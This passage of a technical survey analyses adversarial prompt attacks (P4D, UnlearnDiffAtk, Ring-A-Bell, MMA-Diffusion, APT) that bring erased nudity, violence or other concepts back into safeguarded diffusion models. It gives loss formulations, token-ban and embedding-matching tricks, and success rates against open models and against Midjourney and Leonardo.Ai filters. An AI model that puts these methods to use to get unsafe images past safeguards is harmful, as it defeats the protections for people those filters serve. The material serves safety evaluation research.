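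The nudity classifier's errors don't explain P4D's lead. People who checked the ESD pictures it had flagged found that 6.70% were false alarms for P4D-N and 4.82% for P4D-K. The random versions had rates of 31% and 15%, partly because random strings produce odd pictures unlike the ones the classifier was built for. The optimised prompts also don't depend on one particular starting noise. Chin and colleagues tried each prompt with ten new random seeds, and those P4D-N found on ESD succeeded with 7.4 of the ten on average.

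The same experiments included two harmless objects, cars and French horns. On ESD models with the object erased, at least one version of P4D brought it back in 56.64% of 91 car cases and 72.74% of 200 French horn cases. All 200 French horn cases use the same sentence with different starting noise, so that result covers only one sentence. P4D-N succeeded in 62.62% of the French horn cases and P4D-K in only 29.50%. P4D-K probably did worse because it has to keep the original sentence, including the words that ESD trained the model to steer away from, while P4D-N can drop them.

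Chin and colleagues also compared P4D-N with a gradient-free method by Maus and colleagues, using ten optimisation runs per target. Against nudity erasure with ESD, P4D-N succeeded in nine runs and the gradient-free method in one. The other results were closer, with four successes to three in favour of P4D-N on French horns and four to three in favour of the gradient-free method against negative prompts. Ten runs are too few to rank the methods on these close results. The difference in speed is clearer, since the gradient-free method needed three to five hours per prompt.

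### Searching with the filter switched off

When the safeguard is SLD or a negative prompt, a gradient computed on the whole system also has to pass through the altered guidance calculation. Chin and colleagues tried removing the safeguard during the search and restoring it for the test. They expected a debugging tool to have this option because a developer can turn off any part of the model.

| Failure rate for nudity | Safeguard on during search | Safeguard off during search |
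|---|---|---|
| SLD-MAX, P4D-N | 25.67% | 40.98% |
| SLD-STRONG, P4D-N | 34.03% | 50.25% |
| Negative prompt, P4D-N | 25.44% | 27.93% |
| SLD-MAX, P4D-K | 38.69% | 39.11% |
| SLD-STRONG, P4D-K | 37.84% | 42.79% |
| Negative prompt, P4D-K | 20.36% | 32.46% |

The search found more failures in all six cases, although the safeguard was fully active whenever the researchers tested the prompts. The safeguard makes successful prompts harder for the search to find but doesn't make them less successful, an effect the researchers call "information obfuscation". Researchers who study image classifiers call a similar problem "obfuscated gradients", where a defence looks strong only because the gradients through it are misleading.

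Chin and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because the safeguard narrows the range of embeddings the search can explore. The SLD result may also have a simpler explanation. With its extra step removed, SLD is Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the two networks in P4D's loss are identical, and the search only has to find a different wording for the same picture on an unprotected model. Many such wordings probably exist, and SLD compares every prompt with one fixed safety text, so some would be expected to get past it. If this is right, white-box access to the safeguard didn't help, and on SLD-MAX it made P4D-N considerably worse.

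A low failure rate can therefore reflect a poor search as easily as a good safeguard. Searching more raises the measured rate, as a better search route does. With the filters off, Chin and colleagues ran P4D-N at lengths of 8, 16 and 32 tokens and counted a prompt as a success if any length worked. The rate rose to 66.34% on SLD-MAX, 77.98% on SLD-STRONG, 60.01% with a negative prompt and 77.91% on ESD, which has no filter to switch off. No single-length search exceeded 59% on any of the four.

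### Using the erased model as a classifier

P4D has to hold two models in memory and run both, while UnlearnDiffAtk needs only the erased one. This is possible because of a finding in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) that Stable Diffusion can identify what is in a photograph. The method adds noise to a photograph of a dog and has the network estimate that noise once with the prompt "Samoyed" and once with "Great Pyrenees". It then picks the breed that gives the smaller error, because a correct caption helps the network separate the picture from the noise.

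The method follows from Bayes' rule. Write $e(c)$ for the average error that the network makes on picture $x$ when it reads caption $c$:

$$e(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture with noise $\epsilon$ added. A diffusion model can't compute the probability of a picture given a caption, $p(x \mid c)$, but there is a computable lower bound on its logarithm, and $-e(c)$ approximates that bound up to a constant. Li and colleagues use it in place of the true log-probability. If every caption is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

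$$p(c_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{-e(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-e(c_j)}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp\{e(c_i) - e(c_j)\}}$$

The right-hand form contains only differences between errors. This is very useful in practice because the size of an error depends heavily on which noise the program draws, while the difference between two captions' errors stays fairly stable if the program uses the same noise for both.

Zhang and colleagues treat the adversarial prompt as one of the captions. They take a target picture $x_{\text{tgt}}$ that shows the erased thing, such as a church, and look for the prompt $c'$ that the erased model, used as a classifier, would rate as the most probable caption. In the formula above, that means making the sum in the denominator as small as possible:

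$$\min_{c'} \sum_j \exp\{e(c') - e(c_j)\}$$

Taken literally, this requires a list of competing captions $c_j$ and an error for each of them. Zhang and colleagues avoid both with Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function's values. The exponential is convex, and $e(c') - e(c_j)$ is the average of $2e(c')$ and $-2e(c_j)$, so

$$\exp\{e(c') - e(c_j)\} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\{2e(c')\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\{-2e(c_j)\}$$

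The prompt $c'$ doesn't appear in the last term, so the search can ignore it. The exponential always rises with its argument, so minimising what remains is the same as minimising $e(c')$. That leaves the loss of UnlearnDiffAtk, with $\theta^*$ for the erased model's weights:

$$\min_{c'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_{\text{tgt},t}, c') \rVert_2^2\right]$$

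Zhang and colleagues show that replacing the exact quantity with an upper bound loses nothing when there is a single competing caption. The same is true for any fixed list of competitors, because $\exp\{e(c') - e(c_j)\}$ is $\exp\{e(c')\}$ times a number that doesn't depend on $c'$. Suppose that two competing captions have errors of 2 and 2.5. If the adversarial prompt has an error of 3, its probability is 0.19. If the search lowers that error to 1, the probability rises to 0.63. It would also rise with any other fixed competitors.

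The derivation ends at the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, with the prompt changing instead of the weights. P4D runs a second, plain model to find out what the noise estimate should be. With this loss, UnlearnDiffAtk doesn't need that model. The correct noise is already available because the program drew it, and the target picture supplies the information about what a church looks like.

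That picture can come from a source other than the original model from which the developer erased the concept. Zhang and colleagues mostly used pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, on which the erased models were built. When they switched to pictures from version 2.1, the success rate against ESD fell only from 76.05% to 73.94% for nudity and stayed at 60% for churches. Photographs from the internet also worked.

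The two losses are closer than they look. An ideally trained plain model would predict the average of all the noise consistent with what it sees. Over many pictures made from the same prompt, the errors then add up like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta^*} \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\theta^*} \rVert^2$$

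The left side is UnlearnDiffAtk's loss and the last term is P4D's. The term between them is noise that even the plain model can't predict, and the adversarial prompt doesn't affect it. So with enough pictures, both losses would be lowest for the same prompts.

Chin and colleagues had reached a different conclusion. One of their baselines was a version of PEZ that matched the safeguarded model's estimate to the true noise, which is essentially UnlearnDiffAtk's loss. On ESD it succeeded on 26.59% of the nudity prompts, compared with 50.65% for P4D-N, and they took this as evidence that a search needs information from both models. UnlearnDiffAtk's results make it unlikely that both are needed. Other parts of the set-up probably made the difference, such as Zhang and colleagues' choices to sample 50 time steps for each search and keep the original prompt after the adversarial tokens.

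### Subtracting the failures that need no attack

UnlearnDiffAtk puts five tokens in front of a nudity prompt and three in front of a prompt about a style or an object. Its published success rate counts every prompt that yields the erased content, including those that did so before anyone added a token. Its real contribution is the difference between that rate and the rate with no attack. These are the results for models erased with ESD:

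| Erased content | Prompts | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | UnlearnDiffAtk's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 142 | 20.42% | 69.71% | 76.05% | 55.63 points |
| Van Gogh's style, ranked first | 50 | 2% | 30% | 32% | 30 points |
| Van Gogh's style, in top three | 50 | 16% | 78% | 76% | 60 points |
| Church | 50 | 14% | 56% | 60% | 46 points |
| Parachute | 50 | 4% | 48% | 54% | 50 points |
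| Tench (a fish) | 50 | 2% | 28% | 36% | 34 points |
| Garbage truck | 50 | 2% | 20% | 24% | 22 points |

In the nudity test, ESD failed on 29 of the 142 prompts with no attack and on 108 with it. The attack therefore succeeded on 79 of the 113 prompts that ESD had handled, or 70%. This is close to the comparable figure of 66.58% that Chin and colleagues report for their two searches combined, although the prompts and the amount of searching differed.

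The correction matters most when the erasure is weak. After Unified Concept Editing, which rewrites the cross-attention weights with a formula instead of training them, Van Gogh's style still ranked first in 62% of pictures before any attack and in 94% after one. About two thirds of the attack's apparent success was therefore present before it began. A model edited with Forget-Me-Not, another erasure method, still drew churches for 52% of prompts without an attack and for 96% with one.

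Even without an attack, the rate of unsafe pictures varies with the random noise that generation starts from. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) studies erased concepts that come back when the same prompt is run from another ordinary draw of noise, with no optimisation. A baseline of one picture per prompt can therefore miss failures.

Dropping the second model saved about a quarter of the computing time. On the I2P prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk took 26.29 minutes per prompt on one GPU and P4D took 34.70. UnlearnDiffAtk's advantage in success rate is less certain. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods against ESD with seven different numbers of added tokens. UnlearnDiffAtk led by 6 points at the default setting, which was its best and one of P4D's worst, but by about 3 points on average across all seven.

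### Different judges, different results

Later studies repeated these attacks and got very different numbers. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, applied them to FLUX.1, where the gradient computation must also handle the much larger embeddings of the T5 text encoder and one prompt takes more than 20 minutes. On a FLUX.1 model with nudity erased by ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk raised the share of 109 prompts that produced nudity from 21.10% to 76.14%, which resembles the Stable Diffusion result. The attack also raised the rate on the original FLUX.1, with nothing erased, from 44.04% to 100%, so some of the gain must come from prompts that ask for more nudity rather than from undoing the erasure. Van Gogh's style rose only from 0% to 2% as the classifier's first choice, but from 2% to 24% in its top three.

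*Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter judge that counts only five explicit categories in NudeNet's output. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD erasure, the rate was 0.70% with no attack, 3.51% with UnlearnDiffAtk and 5.26% with P4D. On FLUX.1 with ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk lowered the rate from 3.51% to zero. Jiang and colleagues had reported 76.14% for the same attack, erasure method and base model.

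Both studies present their own attacks, which retrain the erased model, and treat the older methods as competitors to beat, so neither is a neutral repeat. Tae and colleagues also had to write their own versions of attacks that didn't already run on both generators. Even so, the judge probably accounts for much of the gap. Jiang and colleagues observed that UnlearnDiffAtk often produces corrupted pictures, which are hard for any classifier to assess. Results for styles also held up better than those for nudity in Tae and colleagues' tests. On Stable Diffusion with Picasso's style erased by ESD, the share of pictures with Picasso in the top three rose from 6% to 40% with UnlearnDiffAtk and to 50% with P4D.

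Zhang and colleagues add new successes from optimisation to the prompts that already worked without an attack, so their success rates can't fall below the no-attack level. Tae and colleagues' rates can fall below it, as the zero on FLUX.1 does, because their measurements allow for added tokens spoiling a prompt that already worked.

Attacks with the same name can also differ in how hard they search. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* runs P4D with UnlearnDiffAtk's settings: three or five adjustable tokens and 40 iterations over 50 time steps. In the original P4D, Chin and colleagues used 16 tokens for P4D-N and 3,000 updates. A model that withstands the newer version may therefore still fail against the original.

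### Hidden or removed

A few clear cases are enough to show that an erased concept is still in a model's weights, so the exact rate matters little for that purpose. If adding three tokens to a prompt makes an erased model draw a parachute, the knowledge of what parachutes look like must still be in the weights, because three tokens can't contain it. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) similarly sums up a series of recent analyses as showing that erased concepts are often suppressed rather than removed.

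A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between models that avoid a concept and models that can no longer draw it. They applied UnlearnDiffAtk and several other tests to seven erasure methods, using ten kinds of object and three painting styles, and measured how often a classifier recognised the erased concept.

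One of the seven, RECE, repeatedly finds embeddings that would bring the concept back and removes those too. UnlearnDiffAtk raised recognition only from 4.0% to 7.2%, but recognition reached 58.2% when Lu and colleagues let the search use any embedding, including ones that match no token. RECE had made the concept hard to produce with a typed prompt but had left most of it in the model.

Another method, STEREO, resisted both searches, with the classifier recognising the erased concept in 3.7% and 6.3% of the pictures. Lu and colleagues then ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps with the original model and the remaining 40 with the STEREO model. The classifier recognised the concept in 21.2% of the results. The half-finished picture already contains some of the concept, which helps the STEREO model considerably, but finishing it should still be difficult for a model that retained nothing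 of the concept.

Some tests that used no optimisation recovered the erased concept more often than UnlearnDiffAtk. When extra noise was added during generation and the best of several pictures was kept, the classifier recognised the concept 27.7% of the time on ESD-u, compared with 16.6% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several kinds of test. They also found that the most resistant models had usually lost other abilities. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts about 52% of the time after STEREO or plain gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make the concept less likely, compared with 70% or more after either version of ESD.

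These experiments are most useful to people who build safeguards. Chin and colleagues designed P4D for developers, who already have all the weights. Developers can also train against the prompts P4D finds, as the later defence AdvUnlearn does with similar prompts. The experiments show much less about the risk from outsiders. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) describes UnlearnDiffAtk's access to the model as privileged, and *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025) calls direct attacks on models nearly impossible in practice.

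Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but a person who has them seldom needs an adversarial prompt. P4D requires an unrestricted model that already draws the forbidden picture on request. UnlearnDiffAtk's user could instead retrain the model from which the concept was erased. Tae and colleagues' retraining attack takes about 2.4 minutes per concept on Stable Diffusion and then works for every prompt. Users of a hosted service have a reason to look for adversarial prompts, but they can't compute either method's loss on the service's model.

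## Experiments that use only the text encoder

A hosted service can keep its noise predictor private and still use a published text encoder, such as CLIP, to read prompts. A tester can then run the whole search on the encoder and send only the finished prompts to the target. The usual objective is embedding matching. Given a description $p_{\text{tar}}$ that a safeguard would block, the program looks for other tokens $p_{\text{adv}}$ with nearly the same embedding:

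$$\max_{p_{\text{adv}}}\; \cos\big(\tau(p_{\text{adv}}),\, \tau(p_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the text encoder and cos is cosine similarity. Suppose a service blocks any prompt containing "church". The noise predictor receives only embeddings, so a string of other tokens with the same embedding as "a church on a hill" should produce a picture of a church. Each trial also takes very little compute because it involves no denoising.

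If the match were perfect, though, the new prompt would act exactly like the plain description. It would get past a word filter but have no advantage against safeguards that act after the encoder. A model with churches erased would steer away from this prompt as it does from the word, and an image checker would receive the same picture. To get past those safeguards, the prompt's embedding has to differ from the plain description's, and a search that doesn't use the safeguard can't identify which differences help. The prompt may also fail on a model with a different encoder, because the same tokens would produce different embeddings.

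### Making harmless subjects disappear

In the earliest experiments, researchers tried to spoil ordinary pictures. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, added five characters to a harmless prompt, chosen to move its CLIP embedding as far as possible from the original. This is the reverse of embedding matching. They called the attack "query-free" because the search never runs the image generator, whereas an earlier method needed about 10,000 runs per prompt.

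Success meant lowering the CLIP similarity between the original prompt and the resulting pictures. The average over 20 prompts, with ten pictures each, was 0.277 with no attack and 0.271 with five random characters. A gradient search lowered it to 0.226, and a genetic search, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 0.203.

They also removed one subject while leaving the rest of the picture mostly unchanged. To target "a young man", they had ChatGPT write ten short scenes ending with those words, and compared each scene's embedding with and without them. They kept only the dimensions that the words shifted in the same direction in all ten scenes, then searched for characters that changed the embedding along those dimensions. The effect was weaker. Similarity to the targeted subject fell from 0.229 to 0.186, while random characters lowered it to 0.223.

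Zhuang and colleagues blamed the sensitivity of CLIP's text encoder. *CAHS-Attack* (2025) still uses their objective. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tries to reduce the sensitivity by training CLIP text encoders to withstand small spelling changes.

Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM), by Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, had the same aim of making a harmless subject disappear, but its gradients pass through the image generator as well. It differs from the methods described so far in how it handles discrete tokens. ATM gives every token $i$ in the vocabulary an adjustable score $\omega_i$ and turns the scores into weights with a Gumbel softmax:

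$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\omega_i + g_i)/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\omega_j + g_j)/T\big)}$$

The $g_i$ are random numbers that make the search try different tokens, and $T$ is a temperature. The model receives the weighted average of all the token embeddings, which changes smoothly with the scores, so ordinary gradient descent works. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the average is close to a real token's embedding. After 100 steps, the program draws up to 100 real prompts from the learned distribution and tests them. The word for the subject always stays in the prompt.

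Du and colleagues tried this on all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They counted an attack as successful when a CLIP classifier no longer recognised the subject. With short prompts of the form "a photo of" a subject, ATM succeeded for 91.1% of categories and random changes for 79.2%. The gap was wider with long prompts, at 81.2% against 41.4%. But the random changes left the long prompts more similar to the originals (0.94, against 0.84 for ATM), so the gradient probably helped less than this gap suggests.

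### How Ring-A-Bell builds a prompt

Bringing back an erased concept is harder than spoiling a picture, because it requires one particular kind of picture, while almost any wrong picture counts as spoiled. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) approaches this in three steps, which are easiest to follow using a painting style as the example.

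The program begins with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a list of landscapes with and without "with Van Gogh style" at the end. It subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair and averages the differences:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tau(P_i^{\,c}) - \tau(P_i^{\,\text{without } c})\big]$$

The average $\hat{c}$ is the concept direction. Averaging tends to cancel details specific to one landscape and keep what all the pairs share. For example, in two dimensions, differences of $(0.2, 0.9)$ and $(-0.2, 0.7)$ average to $(0, 0.8)$.

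The program then multiplies the direction by a strength $\eta$ and adds it to the embedding of the prompt to be attacked, $P$. If the prompt's embedding is $(5, 1)$ and $\eta$ is 3, the result is $(5, 3.4)$. The subject is unchanged, but the style shifts three times as far as adding the words would shift it. Ring-A-Bell differs from plain matching because its target is more extreme than an ordinary description.

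No prompt is likely to have exactly that embedding, so the last step looks for the $K$ tokens that come closest:

$$\min_{\hat{P}}\; \big\lVert \tau(\hat{P}) - \big(\tau(P) + \eta\,\hat{c}\big)\big\rVert^2$$

This step uses a genetic search instead of gradients. It starts from 200 random prompts, keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target, splices parts of them together, changes some tokens at random and repeats this for 3,000 generations. Hsu and colleagues also tried PEZ, the gradient method by Wen and colleagues. In the nudity tests with ESD, PEZ succeeded on 11.58% of prompts, compared with 35.79% for the genetic search and 12.63% with no attack. PEZ did better than the genetic search against a negative prompt (56.84% compared with 34.74%), but did worse on every model in the violence tests. Gradients reduce the number of trials needed, but this matters less when each trial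 is a single pass through a text encoder.

### What Ring-A-Bell achieved

For the nudity tests, Hsu and colleagues used the 95 I2P prompts that had produced nudity more than half the time. They built the concept direction from 50 pairs, made one picture per prompt with a fixed seed, and counted a picture as nudity if NudeNet detected any of four kinds of exposed body part. Unlike Chin and colleagues, they kept prompts on which the safeguard had already failed without an attack, so the rates have to be compared with those in the no-attack column.

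| Nudity tests | No attack | 8 tokens | 16 tokens | 38 tokens | 77 tokens | Any of three settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 52.63% | 87.37% | 93.68% | 87.37% | 85.26% | 97.89% |
| ESD | 12.63% | 14.74% | 35.79% | 29.47% | 20.00% | 55.79% |
| SLD-Max | 2.11% | 21.05% | 42.11% | 32.63% | 23.16% | 57.89% |
| SLD-Strong | 12.63% | 44.21% | 61.05% | 64.21% | 56.84% | 86.32% |
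| SLD-Medium | 30.53% | 87.37% | 91.58% | 88.42% | 92.63% | 100% |
| Negative prompt | 4.21% | 37.89% | 34.74% | 28.42% | 17.89% | 49.47% |

In the last column, a prompt counts as a success if any of three combinations of length and strength worked, so each prompt gets three tries. Sixteen tokens was the best single length on ESD and SLD-Max, and PEZ had also worked best at about that length.

The rate for plain Stable Diffusion, which has no safeguard to defeat, also rose, from 52.63% to 93.68%, because Ring-A-Bell pushes the prompts further toward nudity. Dividing each safeguarded model's rate by the plain model's roughly separates that effect from a failure of the safeguard. ESD let through about 24% as much nudity as the plain model before the attack and 38% as much after it, a fairly modest change. For SLD-Max the ratio went from 4% to 45%, and for SLD-Medium from 58% to 98%, so SLD-Medium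 had almost stopped working. This pattern makes sense, since ESD changes the noise predictor itself and SLD only corrects its output.

The violence tests used 250 prompts, with Q16 as the judge, and prompts of 77 tokens worked best on most models. The success rate rose from 28% to 80% against a negative prompt, but only from 42.4% to 54% against ESD and from 16% to 19.2% against SLD-Max. These rates depend partly on what the judge detects. With 20 pairs of prompts, all about blood, the rate on ESD was 66%. Adding ten pairs about firearms and robbery lowered it to 54%, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that this is because Q16 detects blood more readily.

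Ring-A-Bell then tested its attack with Stable Diffusion's image checker switched on. On the plain model, the checker cut the attack's success rate from 93.68% to 30.53% for nudity, but only from 96.4% to 82.8% for violence. On ESD with the checker, the success rate for nudity was 9.47%. An image checker is therefore a serious obstacle to this design, but only for content the checker is good at recognising.

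Hsu and colleagues also compared Ring-A-Bell with P4D, which has full access to the target model. With their own detector, P4D's 16-token version succeeded on 21.05% of prompts on ESD, and Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 35.79%. With the more lenient classifier used in P4D's tests, P4D succeeded on 66.31% and Ring-A-Bell on 55.79%. The second comparison is hard to interpret because Ring-A-Bell's results exactly match, on every model, its three-try results with the stricter detector. So the comparison with P4D doesn't show that access to the encoder alone is as good as access to the whole model.

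For cars and Van Gogh's style, the paper shows sample pictures in which the erased concept returns, but it gives no success rates.

### MMA-Diffusion

Ring-A-Bell brings back a general concept, while *MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) aims for a particular scene by matching the embedding of one complete description, using the cosine objective given at the start of this section. The loss compares one summary embedding per prompt, but the noise predictor uses an embedding for every token, so even a very good match may produce a somewhat different picture.

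The search is essentially GCG with a new loss. It starts from 20 random letters and keeps the settings that Zou and colleagues used against chatbots, but it tests each candidate on the text encoder. All 500 steps take about 380 seconds on one GPU, far less than P4D takes.

To get past word filters, the researchers listed sensitive words and gave their tokens a ranking score of minus infinity, which kept them off the shortlist. The search then has to match the target description using the remaining tokens. This sometimes fails, most clearly with people. When the description named Joe Biden and the search could not use his name, the pictures often showed Barack Obama.

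The main test used 1,000 captions of web pictures that a classifier had rated as almost certainly sexual. According to the supplement to the published version of *MMA-Diffusion* (2024), each original caption had to trigger Stable Diffusion's image checker, and the same caption with the sensitive words deleted had to pass it. The remaining words therefore can't explain a success. The search ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder, and the researchers also tried the prompts it found on two other generators. Each rate below is the average over three automatic judges.

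| Generator | One picture per prompt | At least one of four pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 67.54% | 83.37% |
| SLD-Medium | 53.37% | 76.73% |
| SDXL | 44.84% | 73.70% |

About 1,000 sexual prompts from I2P scored 36.58% and 61.27% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 16.42% and 33.44% on SLD-Medium. The corresponding baseline for SDXL is unreliable because its single-picture results are identical to those for a different model in the supplement.

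To count toward these rates, a prompt also had to pass a word filter, but that filter used the same word list that the search had avoided. The prompts were bound to pass it, so the test doesn't show whether they would pass a filter whose list the tester doesn't know.

Yang, Gao and colleagues explain the SLD result by saying that SLD works from a fixed set of sensitive words, which their prompts mostly avoid. But SLD compares noise estimates, not words, so a prompt with the same embedding as the original caption would get the same correction. The researchers don't report how often the original captions succeed on SLD-Medium. If those succeed about as often, the attack only rewords requests that SLD-Medium already fails to stop.

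### Commercial services in 2023

Commercial services gave the prompts a fairer test, because nobody outside the companies knew how their word filters worked. The researchers took 30 descriptions in six categories, made ten adversarial prompts for each, and sent them to the late-2023 versions of the image services Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai. People then judged the pictures. At least one of the ten prompts worked for 83.33% of the descriptions on Midjourney and for 90% on Leonardo.Ai.

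The rates for individual prompts are much lower, at about 32% on Midjourney and 72% on Leonardo.Ai when weighted by the number of prompts in each category. They vary widely by category. Of the 50 prompts for adult content on Midjourney, 22% got past the filter, and 18% of those produced such a picture, for an overall rate of 3.96%. The overall rate for horror was 41.11%. Midjourney let through every prompt aimed at depicting a well-known person, and 48.57% of them worked. The headline rate can therefore be 83% even if the filter stops nearly all of the content it screens most strictly.

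Hsu and colleagues tried Ring-A-Bell on four services in the same period, but edited the prompts by hand until they worked and reported the average number of edits instead of a success rate. Their results show that a determined person could get unsafe pictures from these services, but not how often the method would succeed without manual edits.

### Would a filter catch the gibberish?

Prompts from both methods look like nonsense, so one possible defence is to delete everything that is not a dictionary word. In a test reported in the *MMA-Diffusion* supplement, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to do this, and 87% of the cleaned prompts still produced unsafe pictures on Stable Diffusion. Most of the effect evidently comes from the ordinary words in the prompts, not from the fragments between them.

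This answers only part of the objection, because GPT-3.5 repaired the prompts and passed them on, whereas a real filter could refuse them. The original prompts would probably have very high perplexity, as GCG's suffixes do, so a perplexity filter could block them before any cleaning. The researchers point out that the search could be limited to dictionary words, but a language model may still assign a low probability to a list of unrelated dictionary words.

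Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, restricted their search to whole English words and tested it on a harmless task. They added four words to a prompt to replace its subject with another, such as a bird, and banned the 20 words closest to the new subject. The method succeeded more than 81.8% of the time on two open generators. However, the added words often included some related to the new subject, so a filter that judged meaning might still notice them.

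Yang, Bai and colleagues also found a weakness in embedding matching. They put "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person" into 100 sentence templates and compared the embeddings. In CLIP's text space, sentences from the same template were often close together even when their subjects differed, because the encoder's output depends on every word. The embeddings of the generated pictures grouped by subject instead. A prompt can therefore score well on text similarity and still produce a picture of the wrong subject. To correct for this, they matched the embedding of a reference photograph as well as that of a sentence.

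Filters catch Ring-A-Bell's prompts more easily than MMA-Diffusion's because Ring-A-Bell's search can use forbidden words. Jiang and colleagues found that the five words in CLIP's vocabulary closest to its nudity direction were all plain words for undress. Hsu and colleagues found that three of the four services blocked nearly all of their unedited prompts, and in another team's comparison a word filter cut Ring-A-Bell's success rate to between 0% and 2.5%. MMA-Diffusion's prompts get past simple word lists, but they have not been tested against a filter that rejects improbable text.

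### Newer text encoders

By 2026, researchers were using the published prompts as ready-made tests. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) tests its erasure method on 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts and on Ring-A-Bell sets of 16, 38 and 77 tokens. The prompts are tuned to older CLIP encoders, so the results depend on how closely the new model's encoder resembles the older ones.

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, provide a direct test. Their method, Text Encoder Alignment, erases a concept by retraining only the text encoder, until a second network can no longer distinguish prompts that mention the concept from similar prompts that don't. They ran three fixed sets of nudity prompts on two generations of Stable Diffusion:

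| Prompt set | SD 1.4 | SD 1.4 with ESD | SD 1.4 with TEA | SD 3.5 | SD 3.5 with TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 93.20% | 45.60% | 1.20% | 43.30% | 5.40% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.13% | 26.17% | 0.00% | 37.97% | 6.33% |
| P4D | 86.40% | 26.10% | 2.21% | 47.11% | 10.74% |

Changing SD 1.4's text encoder made the prompts almost completely ineffective, while ESD's changes to the noise predictor weakened them much less. Retraining the encoder also made new prompts harder to find. In one test against TEA, UnlearnDiffAtk, which runs a new search on the erased model, succeeded only 4% of the time.

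The drop from SD 1.4 to SD 3.5 is harder to explain. SD 3.5 adds a T5 encoder, but it is also a different model trained on different data, and may be less likely to produce nudity from any prompt. Without a comparison using ordinary explicit prompts, the encoder's share of the drop is unknown.

Jiang and colleagues used T5 to build Ring-A-Bell's nudity direction from its 50 published pairs, then searched T5's vocabulary for the closest words. The search returned "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline". They argue that CLIP's embeddings reflect the meanings of individual words, while T5's depend heavily on the whole sentence, so a direction averaged over sentences doesn't lead to any useful token.

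Their results on FLUX.1, which uses both encoders, mostly agree. Ring-A-Bell produced nudity for 40.36% of 109 prompts on the unmodified model, slightly below the 44.04% with no attack. On FLUX.1 with nudity erased by ESD, it lowered the rate from 21.10% to 11.01%. But it raised the rate of violence from 65.53% to 75.74% on the unmodified model and from 54.89% to 66.80% after ESD. Farashah and colleagues found that their retrained encoders lowered the success of all three prompt sets on FLUX.1, so the sets must have had some success there beforehand. Tae and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell's search on SD 1.4's CLIP encoder and tried the prompts on FLUX.1. They attribute weaker results there to the two models sharing that encoder only in part.

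Each trial also takes much more compute with a generator such as FLUX.2, whose text encoder is far larger than CLIP. This weakens the main reason for leaving out the image model, which was that trials without it needed little compute.

An encoder-only search can miss an erased concept that is still in the model. On FLUX.1 with ESD, Ring-A-Bell lowered the nudity rate, while UnlearnDiffAtk raised it steeply. When an encoder-only search succeeds, it shows that the safeguard can fail even against someone who has never seen the model's weights, provided that the prompt failed before the attack and the judge is sound.

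## Experiments that see only the output images

A hosted service may keep both its text encoder and its noise predictor private. A tester then sees only the pictures and can't compute any loss inside the service. The tester can still score each picture by running CLIP on their own computer to measure its similarity to a photograph of a church or to the word "church". The score shows how well a prompt worked but, unlike a gradient, doesn't suggest which word to change.

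Researchers who see only the output images can't compute gradients through the image generator, so they run more trials. Some let a language model propose prompts and keep the ones whose pictures score best. Others change the language model's weights slightly and estimate a gradient from the change in scores.

### How APT builds a suffix

APT, the method by Liu and colleagues, gets its proposals from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The tester supplies a set of ordinary prompts, 50 reference pictures of the unwanted content and a list of words for it. Liu and colleagues worked mainly on nudity and violence, but suppose the unwanted content is a church. Given the prompt "a village in the snow", the safeguarded model draws the village without one.

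Llama proposes 12 tokens that could follow the prompt. The target draws a picture for each extended prompt, and CLIP scores the pictures:

$$\ell_{\text{align}}(x, S_t) = \text{sim}\big(G([x, S_t]),\, I\big) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|}\sum_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \text{sim}\big(G([x, S_t]),\, w\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $S_t$ is the suffix after $t$ tokens, and $G([x, S_t])$ is the picture that the target model generates from both. $I$ is a randomly chosen reference picture, $\mathcal{W}$ is the word list, and sim is CLIP similarity. The program keeps four promising suffixes, uses Llama to generate 12 continuations of each, and repeats this until the suffixes have 15 tokens. With one picture per candidate, building one suffix takes 684 pictures.

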